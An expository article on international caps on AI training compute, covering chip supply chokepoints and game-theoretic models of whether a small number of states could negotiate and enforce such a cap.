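# Few Capable States and Chip Chokepoints as Aids to Enforcing Limits on AI Development

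## Compute caps and the argument from concentration

A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers who fear catastrophe from AI systems far more capable than today's have proposed that states write such a cap into an international agreement. Many of these proposals rely on the fact that only a few states and firms can train the most capable models, and that the specialized chips they need depend on a handful of suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of those chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. An agreement should be easier to reach among so few parties, and control of the chips should help enforce it.

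### Training compute and capability

Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines training compute as the total amount of arithmetic this takes over the whole run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. A slow cluster can therefore reach the same total as a fast one if it runs for longer.

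The compute needed to train a language model is approximately six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The factor of six arises because each token requires about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

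Compute matters because of scaling laws. As developers add compute, data and parameters, a model's error in predicting unseen text falls along a smooth curve, roughly a power law, so developers can estimate the gain from a training run before paying for it. They have scaled up accordingly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or so, and developers made up the difference by buying more chips, which is a large part of why so few of them remain at the frontier.

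Prediction error is not the same as capability, though. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson studied the link between compute and capability more directly, using the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Holding developer and release period fixed, they found that ten times more compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, which would take a model from 50 percent to about 69. Compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but 80 to 90 percent among the best models.

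In the same data, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell fifty-fold over the period, which is a reason for caution about compute caps. Compute predicts who can reach the frontier much better than it predicts who can match the frontier of two years earlier. The compute estimates are also based only on parameters and tokens, so they largely miss what developers now use for reinforcement learning after the main training run and for longer reasoning when a model answers a question.

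*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that freshly trained larger base models often score below smaller ones, but that the best score attainable after further tuning rises consistently with the compute used in the original training run. The second relation is more useful to a regulator, who needs to know how capable someone could make a model.

### What a cap would forbid

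The most detailed recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers expect that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

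This ceiling is low enough that it would have banned the training of two models that were public in 2025, though people could go on using them. By Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with freely available weights, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and say they chose a cautious number for that reason. They would also restrict research on training methods, because better methods get more capability out of the same 10^24 FLOP.

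A second rule bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside monitored facilities. In 2025 that much hardware cost about $500,000. The rule exists because an inspector can't observe a FLOP total from outside, whereas chips are physical objects with known speeds. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 16 of them running at full speed would take about two years to reach the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) accordingly allows for thresholds in either total FLOP or FLOP/s.

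### Why a cap needs enforcement

Suppose two states, A and B, each prefer both staying under the cap to both exceeding it, but each would do best by exceeding it alone. The payoffs below are invented, and only their ranking matters. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B keeps the cap | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A exceeds it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the cap, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by cheating. A does better by cheating in both cases, and so does B, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls escaping it collaboration, and holds that this takes formal arrangements to watch for cheating and secure compliance. One of his examples is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United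 States and the Soviet Union.

Compare two states choosing a railway gauge, where A has a mild preference for wide track and B for narrow.

| | B builds wide | B builds narrow |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds wide** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A builds narrow** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

They may argue for years over which gauge to adopt. But once both have built wide-gauge track, B's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if it alone switched, because its trains would stop at the border. This is Stein's coordination problem, and he calls its solutions self-enforcing, since nobody needs to send inspectors.

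Stein used "self-enforcing" narrowly, for agreements where cheating immediately hurts the party that cheats. The economist Lester Telser had used it more broadly, to include agreements where each party expects to lose more from the others' later responses than it would gain by cheating. A cap with the payoffs in the first table could be self-enforcing only in Telser's sense, through the threat of those later responses. Stein doubted that this threat does much to restrain states. He argued that repeated play supports restraint when the players expect it to continue indefinitely, and that states that fear for their survival cannot count on it continuing.

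The 5 for lone cheating in the first table assumes that a state can race ahead and enjoy the result. A government convinced that it would lose control of what it built might put that outcome at 2. A would then do best to keep the cap if B kept it, so the remaining problem would be trust, and inspections would serve mainly to reassure. Scher and colleagues think the danger is of this kind. Governments don't yet seem to agree. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes in *Verification of Frontier AI* that major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a national security priority, which fits the 5 better than the 2.

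The political scientist James Fearon raises a further complication in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He rejects the sorting of issues into coordination or collaboration, and argues that nearly every agreement involves a bargaining problem first and an enforcement problem afterwards. The parties to a compute cap would have to settle its level, the chips it covers and who may inspect whom, and they would disagree about all of it before anyone had a chance to cheat. Fearon also shows that conditions that help enforcement can make bargaining harder. When states care a great deal about the future, the threat of later retaliation works better, but they also bargain harder because they expect to live with the terms for a long time.

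### Why compute, and not data or algorithms

An AI model needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to combine them. A treaty could in principle restrict any of these. Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for targeting compute in February 2024. Their market figures date from then, but most later proposals still start from the four properties of compute they identified.

The first is detectability. At the time of their paper, a leading AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts. Amazon had announced one with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. A building like that needs permits, a grid connection and a lot of visible cooling equipment. An owner could still put it underground, and satellite images don't reveal which computations its chips are running.

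Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one job also can't do another. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because they are easy to copy once published. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Then there is quantifiability. An inspector can count chips and multiply by their rated speed, while nobody has a comparable measure of research talent.

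Finally, supply is concentrated because several steps in making an AI chip depend on a few firms, and newcomers can't join them quickly. EUV lithography, which prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and rate no other input high on any. These ratings are judgments that don't rest on measurement, and some of the properties are more durable than others. Excludability and quantifiability come from compute being physical hardware. Detectability depends on how large a training run has to be, which changes as methods improve. Concentration describes the market at a particular date and can also change.

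### The argument in five premises

The UN Scientific Advisory Board reasons in one step that because the capability is concentrated, a verification system would require buy-in from fewer players. The full argument for an enforceable cap needs five premises.

1. Few actors can train frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given date. This is false if many others could reach the frontier themselves, or could soon overtake leaders who had stopped.

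2. Few actors cooperate more easily than many, a claim that goes back to the economist Mancur Olson and, for relations between states, the political scientist Kenneth Oye. It is false here if the few are rivals for whom cheating stays attractive however small the group.

3. The chips pass through few suppliers. A buyer who could get comparable chips from a source outside those suppliers' reach would falsify this.

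4. Control of those suppliers allows the parties to detect cheating and punish it. The premise fails if a cheat can finish a forbidden run on chips that it already owns, smuggles or rents abroad, before the loss of new supply hurts.

5. All this will last long enough to matter. It won't if rival chipmakers, or training methods that need far less compute, arrive before the cap has served its purpose.

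The first two premises concern concentration among the builders of models, and the next two concern concentration among the suppliers of chips. Either kind can exist without the other. If two superpowers each had a complete chip industry, few parties would need to negotiate, but neither could cut off the other's supply. With a hundred builders who all depended on one factory, an agreement would involve many more parties, though whoever controlled the factory could cut off any of them.

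The few states that enforce limits also have to include more than the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if the United States and China made a deal with no enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which covers several tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish three: stopping forbidden use of monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips. Concentrated supply helps most with new chips. It helps little with existing ones, and the research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, leaving 4.5 million less well accounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first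 task to become intractable as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. They assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, so even their more hopeful conclusion about new chips assumes that the states hosting the suppliers cooperate.

A and B are interchangeable in the first payoff table, but the United States and China don't have equal control over the actual supply chain. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are all based in the United States or in places closely aligned with it, so Washington can punish Beijing in a way that Beijing can't match. Premise 4 could therefore hold for only one of the two parties.

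How long the fifth premise must hold depends on the cap's purpose. Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last decades, and they warn that supply bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed. A cap meant to give safety research three or four more years would need the bottlenecks to last only that long.

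## Why small groups are expected to cooperate more easily

According to premise 2, few actors cooperate more easily than many. David Hume made an early version of this argument. He thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow they owned together, because each could see that the project would fail if he didn't do his part. He thought a thousand neighbours could not reach such an agreement, because each would try to leave the trouble and expense to the others.

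### When one member will pay for everyone

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gave this intuition an economic basis. He asked when self-interested members of a group will pay for a collective good, meaning one that its provider can't withhold from the rest of the group. If the good costs C in total and is worth V to the whole group, a member who receives a fraction F of that value gains FV. That member would rather pay the full cost alone than go without the good whenever FV is greater than C, or equivalently, when F is greater than C/V.

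Suppose a satellite network that watches for undeclared data centers costs 20 and is worth a total of 100 to everyone who benefits from it. C/V is then 0.2, so any member that gets more than a fifth of the benefit would buy the network alone if it had to.

- **Three states with benefits of 60, 30 and 10.** The largest would gain 60 for an outlay of 20, and even the second would come out 10 ahead. Olson calls this a privileged group, and he presumes that it will get the good, perhaps without any agreement at all.
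- **Ten states with benefits of 10 each.** None of them would pay 20 alone, but an even split costs each only 2. If one stops paying, the bill for each of the others rises to 2.22. They will notice, and may stop paying too. The shirker might foresee this and carry on paying, or might not. Olson calls this an intermediate group and regards the outcome as indeterminate.
- **A thousand beneficiaries with 0.1 each.** An even split costs each of them 0.02, and one defector adds about 0.00002 to everyone else's bill. Nobody reacts, so nobody has a reason to pay. This is a latent group. It acts only if there is some selective incentive, a reward or punishment that depends on whether the individual member paid.

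Olson distinguishes intermediate from latent groups by whether one member's conduct is noticeable to any other, not by a particular number of members. He defines noticeability by the information the group actually has, so a group can improve its prospects by publishing who has contributed. He knew of no group that had done much beyond that to make its members' contributions more visible. Larger groups are also harder to organize, since their members must find one another, bargain over shares and staff any body they create before they get any of the collective good.

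Privileged groups still tend to buy too little of the good, and their largest member bears a disproportionate share of the cost. Suppose the three states can buy more or less satellite coverage, and each unit costs 1. The largest state gets 60 percent of the benefit, so it stops buying when the last unit brings the group about 1.67, although the group would gain from more. The second state gets 30 percent, so it would buy only units that bring the group at least 3.33, and the largest has already bought all of those. The two smaller states pay nothing, and the largest pays the whole cost for 60 percent of the benefit. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, without meaning any moral judgment, and thought it could help explain why large countries carry so much of the cost of the United Nations and NATO. The largest state can threaten to buy less, but it would suffer more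 than the others if it did. Olson concedes that the simple version overstates the imbalance, because a state that has spent heavily on the good values its remaining money more, while the others have money to spare.

One large state might well pay for the monitoring that a compute cap needs, but it can't exercise restraint on behalf of the others. Scher and colleagues expect that a Chinese company would soon catch up if the United States paused alone. A lasting cap needs at least two parties to act together, so even a group of two or three is an intermediate group at best. Its small size makes an agreement possible, but isn't enough to presume that one will happen.

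A cap also resembles a cartel in some ways. Olson distinguishes inclusive groups from exclusive ones. Inclusive groups welcome new members because sharing the benefit with others takes little or nothing from those who already have it. Firms that hold back output to raise the price form an exclusive group, and a firm outside the cartel can expand its sales until it has taken the members' whole gain. Nearly every firm therefore has to join, and each can demand a larger share before it does. If governments want a cap mainly so that no rival gets ahead, a capable state that stays out could do similar damage. Having few capable states then means fewer potential holdouts, though each can drive a harder bargain than a member of an inclusive group could.

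Olson's evidence for small groups is suggestive but not very close to this problem. One study he cites found that in a large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that didn't averaged 14. Another found that groups of five boys generally outperformed groups of twelve. Unlike rival governments, committees of colleagues and groups of boys can look to someone in charge.

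### Why numbers matter between states

In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Oye thought that when no authority governs states, their prospects for cooperation depend on their payoffs, how much they expect and value future dealings with one another, and how many of them there are. He gave three reasons why cooperation is harder among more states.

One reason is that an agreement is easier to find and negotiate when fewer governments are involved. Avoiding nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis took cooperation between two governments. Many more were involved in 1914, and it was much harder even to work out whose interests mattered and what terms would satisfy them. A cap between the United States and China involves one bilateral relationship, while a cap among three states would involve three and a cap among ten would involve 45. Each additional government is also likely to want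 different terms.

A larger group is also more likely to contain a state that won't or can't keep its word. Oye lists states that care little about the future, states too weak at home to carry out a consistent policy, and states that can't tell whether others are cheating. If each state independently had a 10 percent chance of being unreliable in one of these ways, the chance of at least one unreliable state would be 19 percent in a group of two, 27 percent in a group of three and 65 percent in a group of ten.

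Oye uses "recognition" for the ability to tell cooperation from defection and "control" for the ability to respond as planned. Control fails when domestic interests resist a change of policy. Arms suppliers, for example, tend to fight the cancellation of a weapon even when it is a response to a rival's move. Under a compute cap between two states, each government would have to recognize the other's violations and control its own developers. Many of the leading developers are private companies, so the cap would depend on the conduct of more actors than the two signatories.

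The last reason is that cheats are harder to punish in a large group. In tit-for-tat, a player begins by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did last. This works well between two players because the retaliation hits only the one who cheated. Oye imagines twenty prisoners, any one of whom can get all the others convicted by confessing. A prisoner who confesses in retaliation punishes one cheat and eighteen others who kept quiet, and some of those may retaliate in turn. He argues that under the alliances of 1914, retaliating against one member of an alliance amounted to retaliating against all of them.

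The same problem would arise under a cap with three or more members. If China broke the cap and the United States responded by resuming large training runs, a third member that had complied would face two racing states and might well start racing too. With only two members, the only one harmed by retaliation would be the one that broke the cap.

In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), which closes the same collection as Oye's essay, political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argue that retaliation can sustain cooperation if the players can identify defectors, can aim their retaliation at them, and have enough long-run incentive to punish them. They call the difficulty of meeting these conditions the sanctioning problem. The incentive to punish can be weak because punishment is itself a collective good. It burdens the punisher, while every cooperator benefits from the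 deterrent. In a two-state cap, the victim of cheating is the only possible enforcer. In a three-state cap, each of the two victims might prefer the other to give up its chip sales to the cheat.

One way Oye discusses for states to cooperate when there are many of them is to build a regime, a set of shared rules and institutions. His example is CoCom, the committee through which NATO members and Japan limited sales of militarily useful goods to the Soviet Union. CoCom's list defined which exports counted as defection, so members did not need to retaliate against one another over anything not on it. A regime can also organize collective enforcement against violators alone. But setting up a regime itself requires quite a lot of cooperation.

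The other way is to reduce the number of players, such as by opening trade with one partner at a time. This also reduces the gains from cooperation, and excluded states may try to undermine the arrangement. Nor does it work for every problem. Oye points out that if a single supplier sells to the target of a strategic embargo, that can be enough to give the target the technology it wants. Two states could agree on a compute cap between themselves, but if they relied on withholding chips to enforce it, they would need every state that hosts an adequate alternative supplier to take part. The group that agrees on the cap may therefore differ in size from the group that enforces it.

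### The repeated dilemma with n players

A simple model can separate the effect of the number of states from the effect of repetition. Suppose n states decide every year whether to keep a compute cap. A state that keeps it loses c in profits and military capability, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. Assume b is less than c, so no state would hold back alone, and nb is more than c, so all of them prefer universal restraint to none.

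If every state keeps the cap, each receives nb − c a year. A state that cheats alone saves c but loses the benefit b of its own restraint, so it receives (n − 1)b, which is c − b more than it would receive by complying. If no state keeps the cap, each receives 0.

Now suppose all states keep the cap until somebody cheats, after which nobody ever keeps it again. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a state values next year's payoff relative to this year's. A payoff received every year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) times its annual amount, because 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to that. A cheat gets one good year and nothing afterwards. Each state therefore does at least as well by keeping the cap if

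(nb − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (n − 1)b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (c − b)/((n − 1)b).

The numerator is what a state gains in the one year it benefits from cheating, and the denominator is what the restraint of all the other states is worth to it each year. If the threshold is low, even fairly impatient states can sustain the cap.

How the threshold changes with n depends on what happens to b. If b stays fixed, the denominator grows with every new member and the threshold falls. But suppose the group shares a fixed total benefit B from each state's restraint, so that b = B/n. The threshold becomes (nc − B)/((n − 1)B), which rises with n as long as B is greater than c. With c = 1, the results are:

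| Number of states | Lowest δ if b stays at 0.75 | Lowest δ if B = 1.5 is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

With b fixed, the result is the opposite of what premise 2 suggests. Ten states can sustain the cap even if they care very little about the future, because each would lose the cooperation of nine partners by breaking it. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, found the same pattern in a more general economic model. When he held the amount of the good fixed, the lowest discount factor that allowed cooperation fell toward zero as the group grew.

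Dividing a fixed benefit favors small groups. In the example, the threshold rises toward c/B, or 0.67, as the group grows but never passes it, so a large group of patient states could still cooperate.

The case that fits a compute cap depends on why governments want one. If restraint by one state lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone, a new member doesn't dilute the benefit to the others, and the fixed-b column fits better. A state with hardly any chips would contribute much less than 0.75, though, so adding it would help little. If the benefit is a share of something limited, such as a market or the money saved by not matching a rival's military AI, the divided column fits better, and a third member raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.50. Governments would probably care about both kinds of benefit. Neither column covers states that care mainly about how they do relative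 to one another.

Small changes to the assumptions can also reverse the effect of group size. In *Public good provision in a repeated game*, Pecorino and Temimi (2007) added a small fixed cost of participation to a model of firms lobbying for a tariff. This made cooperation inevitably break down in large groups, where it had survived without the cost. In another version, members directly valued a fully rival good (one member's use leaves less for the others), and large groups could cooperate despite the cost. They conclude that Olson was only partly right. The fixed costs of a compute cap would include hosting inspectors and keeping a register of chips, and these might deter states that expect to gain little.

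Wang and Zudenkova's *Non-monotonic group-size effect in repeated provision of public goods* (2016) models groups whose members are sometimes temporarily unable to contribute. In the model, a larger group has more free-riding but also an advantage of scale that supports cooperation. Free-riding outweighs that advantage only once the group is relatively large, so two members aren't necessarily better than three.

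Laboratory evidence is similarly mixed. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (2014) reports that larger groups cooperated more than smaller ones in a public goods game, where players decide how much money to put into a common pool, but less in an n-person prisoner's dilemma. Because the games lasted only one round, they don't test the effect of threatened future punishment, but the results are evidence against the idea that larger groups cooperate less whatever the payoffs.

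A more basic limit on repetition, which Oye notes, is that the argument requires payoffs to stay roughly the same from one round to the next. Military budgets fit this fairly well, but a surprise attack doesn't, since a successful one changes every later round. A forbidden training run that gave one state a decisive lead would be much more like a surprise attack. The other states could no longer inflict the losses that were supposed to deter cheating, and the thresholds in the table would not apply.

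### Detection and punishment

So repetition alone doesn't give small groups an advantage. They gain one if members divide a limited benefit, or if monitoring or punishment works better in small groups. The calculation above left out differences in monitoring and punishment because it assumed that everyone sees a violation within a year and then abandons the cap.

Suppose instead that a violation takes k years to come to light. The cheat now collects (n − 1)b for k years before cooperation ends, and the condition becomes

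δ^k ≥ (c − b)/((n − 1)b).

With b still at 0.75, two states that detect cheating within a year need a discount factor of at least 0.33. Ten states that take three years to detect it also need 0.33, which is the cube root of 0.037, their threshold when detection takes one year. The slower detection cancels the benefit of having eight more partners. Two states that also took three years would need 0.69, so being a group of only two does little to help rivals who can't see into each other's data centers.

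Detection plausibly slows as membership grows, because an inspectorate with the same staff has more sites to visit, whereas each party to a two-state cap can point all its satellites and analysts at the other. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) generalize this point in *Repeated Games with Many Players*. They divide the amount of information a monitoring system can carry about the players' actions by the number of players. If the result is much smaller than the discount rate (the rate at which players mark down future payoffs), cooperation is impossible. They also prove a near converse, that groups with good enough monitoring can cooperate. A large treaty would therefore need an inspectorate that grows with its membership.

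Punishment can fail even with three members. Again let b be 0.75 and c be 1. In a two-state cap, a victim that keeps restraining itself alone gets 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 a year, while abandoning the cap gets it 0, so it is better off carrying out its threat to leave. In a three-state cap, the two victims can keep the cap without the cheat and get 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 each, so they are better off overlooking the violation than letting the cap collapse, which would leave them with 0. A state that expects this response gets 1.5 a year from cheating and 1.25 from keeping the cap, so it will cheat however patient it is.

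The threat of collapse is still coherent, because if each victim expects the other to abandon the cap, it does best to abandon it too. But the two victims would have an obvious interest in persuading each other to keep the cap, and the cheat would know that. With b fixed, adding members reduces the patience needed for the threat to work, but the victims lose more by carrying it out.

Larger groups can get around this if they have a punishment that falls mainly on the cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) show that in large populations likely to contain some players who always defect, cooperation can survive only if the other players can hold defectors' payoffs below the population average. Otherwise, rational players do better by joining the defectors, and cooperation breaks down. In the three-state example, any sanction that reduced the cheat's payoff by more than 0.25 a year would remove its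 reason to cheat, provided the other two states lost little enough by imposing it that they would still keep the cap between themselves. Refusing to sell chips to the cheat could be such a sanction.

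## When having few players does not help

### When the victims would rather forgive

In the three-state example, the two victims did better by overlooking a violation than by letting the cap collapse. This problem is general. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, calculated how many states an agreement can include before its members lose their reason to carry out their threats.

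Barrett's model has N identical states, each of which either cooperates or defects. If z of them cooperate, a defector receives bz and a cooperator receives dz − c, where c is the cost of cooperating, b is what each cooperator adds to a defector's payoff, and d is what it adds to a cooperator's. He assumes that c is greater than d, so that no state would cooperate alone, that d is at least as large as b, and that every additional cooperator raises the total payoff. The earlier model of a compute cap is the special case in which b and d are equal.

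The states in Barrett's model are almost perfectly patient, so a threat to defect forever after one violation would deter cheating if everyone believed it. But governments can meet after a violation, and all of them, including the cheat, would gain by agreeing to start again. Barrett therefore allows only punishments that the punishing states would not jointly prefer to cancel. The strategy that does best under this requirement is Getting-Even, in which a state that cheats for one period must cooperate in the next while all the others defect. Everyone then cooperates again.

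While the cheat makes amends, it is the only cooperator, so each of the others receives b. If they let it off, they would each receive dN − c. They will carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large as dN − c, which rearranges to

N ≤ (b + c)/d.

Suppose b and d are 3 and c is 4, which are the payoffs from the earlier three-state example multiplied by four. The limit is 7/3, so two states can sustain full cooperation and three can't. Punishing is worth 3 to the victim in both cases, but forgiving is worth 2 with two states and 5 with three.

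In another of Barrett's examples, b and d are 1 and c is 149, which limits full cooperation to 150 states. Each state gives up 149 to gain 150, so it ends up only 1 better off. The others lose nothing by punishing a defector because they gain so little from cooperating. Barrett concludes that the limit is below three countries for some problems and at least 200 for others, but that very large groups can cooperate fully only when the total gains are small.

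How many states can sustain a compute cap depends largely on how dangerous governments think frontier training is. If each state's restraint greatly reduces a shared danger, d is only a little below c and the limit is close to two. If restraint means giving up a lot of profit and military capability for a modest reduction in risk, more states could sustain a cap, though they would benefit less from it. If the danger looks so great that d exceeds c, each state would hold back without any agreement. Barrett thinks something like this happened with the ozone layer, where every industrial country would have wanted to ban the most harmful chemicals even if no other country did.

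Two states always pass Barrett's test, because his other assumptions imply that (b + c)/d is greater than 2. His result is therefore an objection to assuming that three or four states are still few enough, but not to a cap between the United States and China alone.

He also considers who would join a treaty whose members always comply. With b and d at 3, c at 4 and five states in all, two sign and three stay out. The members get 2 each and the outsiders get 6. An outsider would get only 5 by joining, so it stays out. Perfect inspections of a compute cap's members wouldn't change this, because the outsiders aren't breaking any promise.

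Targeted sanctions can relax both limits. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riding on the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable mechanism. Denying chips to non-members might also deter free riding on a compute cap. His formula covers only agreements whose members can do nothing beyond withdrawing their own cooperation.

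### Rivals who compare themselves with each other

Barrett assumes that states care only about their own payoffs. Rival states may also care about doing better than each other, which political scientists call a concern for relative gains. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) argues that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters less when there are more. If so, an agreement between the United States and China might be the hardest case, even though it has the fewest possible parties.

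Some invented numbers show why. In the first payoff table, mutual restraint gave each state 3 and mutual racing gave each 1, while a state that cheated alone got 5 and its victim got 0. Now suppose each state subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Restraint is then worth 1.5 and racing 0.5, but cheating is still worth 5. If any violation ends the cap for good, the lowest discount factor that sustains it rises from 0.50 to 0.78. If each state subtracts all of its rival's payoff, restraint and racing are both worth 0, and the cap cannot be sustained however patient the states are.

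The earlier model with n states shows how the number of states matters. In that model, a state that restrains itself loses 1, and every state, including that one, gains 0.75. In the last column below, each state subtracts half of the others' average payoff from its own.

| Number of states | Lowest δ if states care only about their own payoff | Lowest δ if they subtract half the others' average |
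|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

A state that cheats gets ahead of every other state by 1 however many there are, but it loses more cooperation in a larger group. Rivalry raises the required discount factor by 0.38 with two states and by only 0.12 with ten. If the states divide a fixed benefit of 1.5, the increase also shrinks in larger groups, from 0.38 to 0.16, but the required discount factor still rises with the number of states.

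Third parties can also make an unequal deal easier to accept. Suppose a trade agreement gives state A a gain of 2 and state B a gain of 3. If they are the only two states, A falls behind, but if eight others gain nothing, A falls behind one state and moves ahead of eight. A compute cap on A and B lacks this advantage if the other eight stay outside it, because they can catch up with both while the cap holds.

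Adding members to a treaty also helps only if governments compare themselves with those members. If the United States and China each compared itself mainly with the other, a treaty with ten signatories would still have the two-state problem.

Snidal adds that a concern for relative gains matters much less when the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma. For example, a government that fears losing control of what it builds may value a lone lead at 2, not 5. If it subtracts half its rival's payoff from its own, cheating (2) becomes more attractive than restraint (1.5), but a discount factor of 0.33 is enough to sustain the cap, compared with 0.78 when a lone lead is worth 5. Convincing governments that a lone lead is dangerous might therefore strengthen a two-state cap more than adding members would.

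Fearon warns against treating every hard bargain as a relative-gains problem. In his account, that problem arises only when a state fears that its partner will use its greater gains for military threats or economic extortion. He found little evidence of this fear in trade disputes between the United States, Europe and Japan. It is more plausible for a technology with obvious military uses.

### Holding out for better terms

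Even two governments that trusted each other to keep a cap would have to agree on its terms. In Fearon's model, two states choose between two versions of an agreement. The first state prefers a version that gives it x a year, the second prefers one that gives the first state only y, and under either version the second state gets 1 minus whatever the first gets. Each holds out until one gives way. While they wait, they bear yearly costs of c₁ and c₂ from having no agreement, and both discount the future at a yearly rate of r. If they don't settle immediately, the average wait is

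(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

More patient states have a lower discount rate, r, so they hold out longer for better terms. They value those terms more and lose less by settling next year instead of this year.

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, the lack of an agreement costs each state 5 a year, and r is 10 percent. The first row below gives the result, and the other rows apply his formula to different values.

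| Yearly discount rate | Yearly cost to each state of no agreement | Average wait | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 5 | 2 years | 39% |
| 1% | 5 | 10 years | 10% |
| 10% | 1 | 5 years | 18% |

These waits are the longest possible in the model, which also has equilibria with quicker settlements. The last row is perhaps the most relevant to AI. Governments that see little harm in racing have little reason to settle quickly, even when there are few of them.

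Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. Its two principal players could expect to deal with each other for a long time, yet they kept paying for an arms race. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States shouldn't give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to bear the costs of the race until the other side gave way. A government that expected its lead in chips to grow could reason similarly about a compute cap.

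Monitoring was also an obstacle, because the Soviet Union thought inspectors would spy and refused to allow them on its territory. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told an American envoy that you can't stop a mouse in a room from going for the cheese. Reconnaissance satellites let the two sides verify limits on missiles without inspectors on the ground, which opened the way for the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1972. In those talks, the two sides mainly disagreed over which missiles to count and how many each could have.

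Fearon points out that states bargain seriously only when they expect to be able to enforce the result. The negotiations that historians study therefore tend to be ones where enforcement already looked manageable, so they don't show that enforcement is the easy part. States may never have tried to negotiate agreements that seemed unenforceable.

His result on patience also depends on there being only two possible agreements. In standard models, if states can propose any compromise and know how much the other side values a deal, they settle at once. Delays can return when they don't know, because a state can hold out to show that it can tolerate the wait. A compute cap is a number, so states can split the difference on it more easily than on rules about who may enter whose data centers, and each government has reason to hide how badly it wants a deal.

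A shorter agreement should also be quicker to negotiate, because each side gains less from better terms. This favors a cap lasting three or four years over one meant to last for decades, at least as a first step.

### One missing state

In Barrett's model, a fifth state that refuses to cooperate reduces the benefit to the other four but doesn't eliminate it. With other goods, a single holdout can eliminate the benefit for everyone. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer called these weakest-link goods. His example was an island where each landowner maintains the sea wall along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the smallest contribution determines how safe everyone is.

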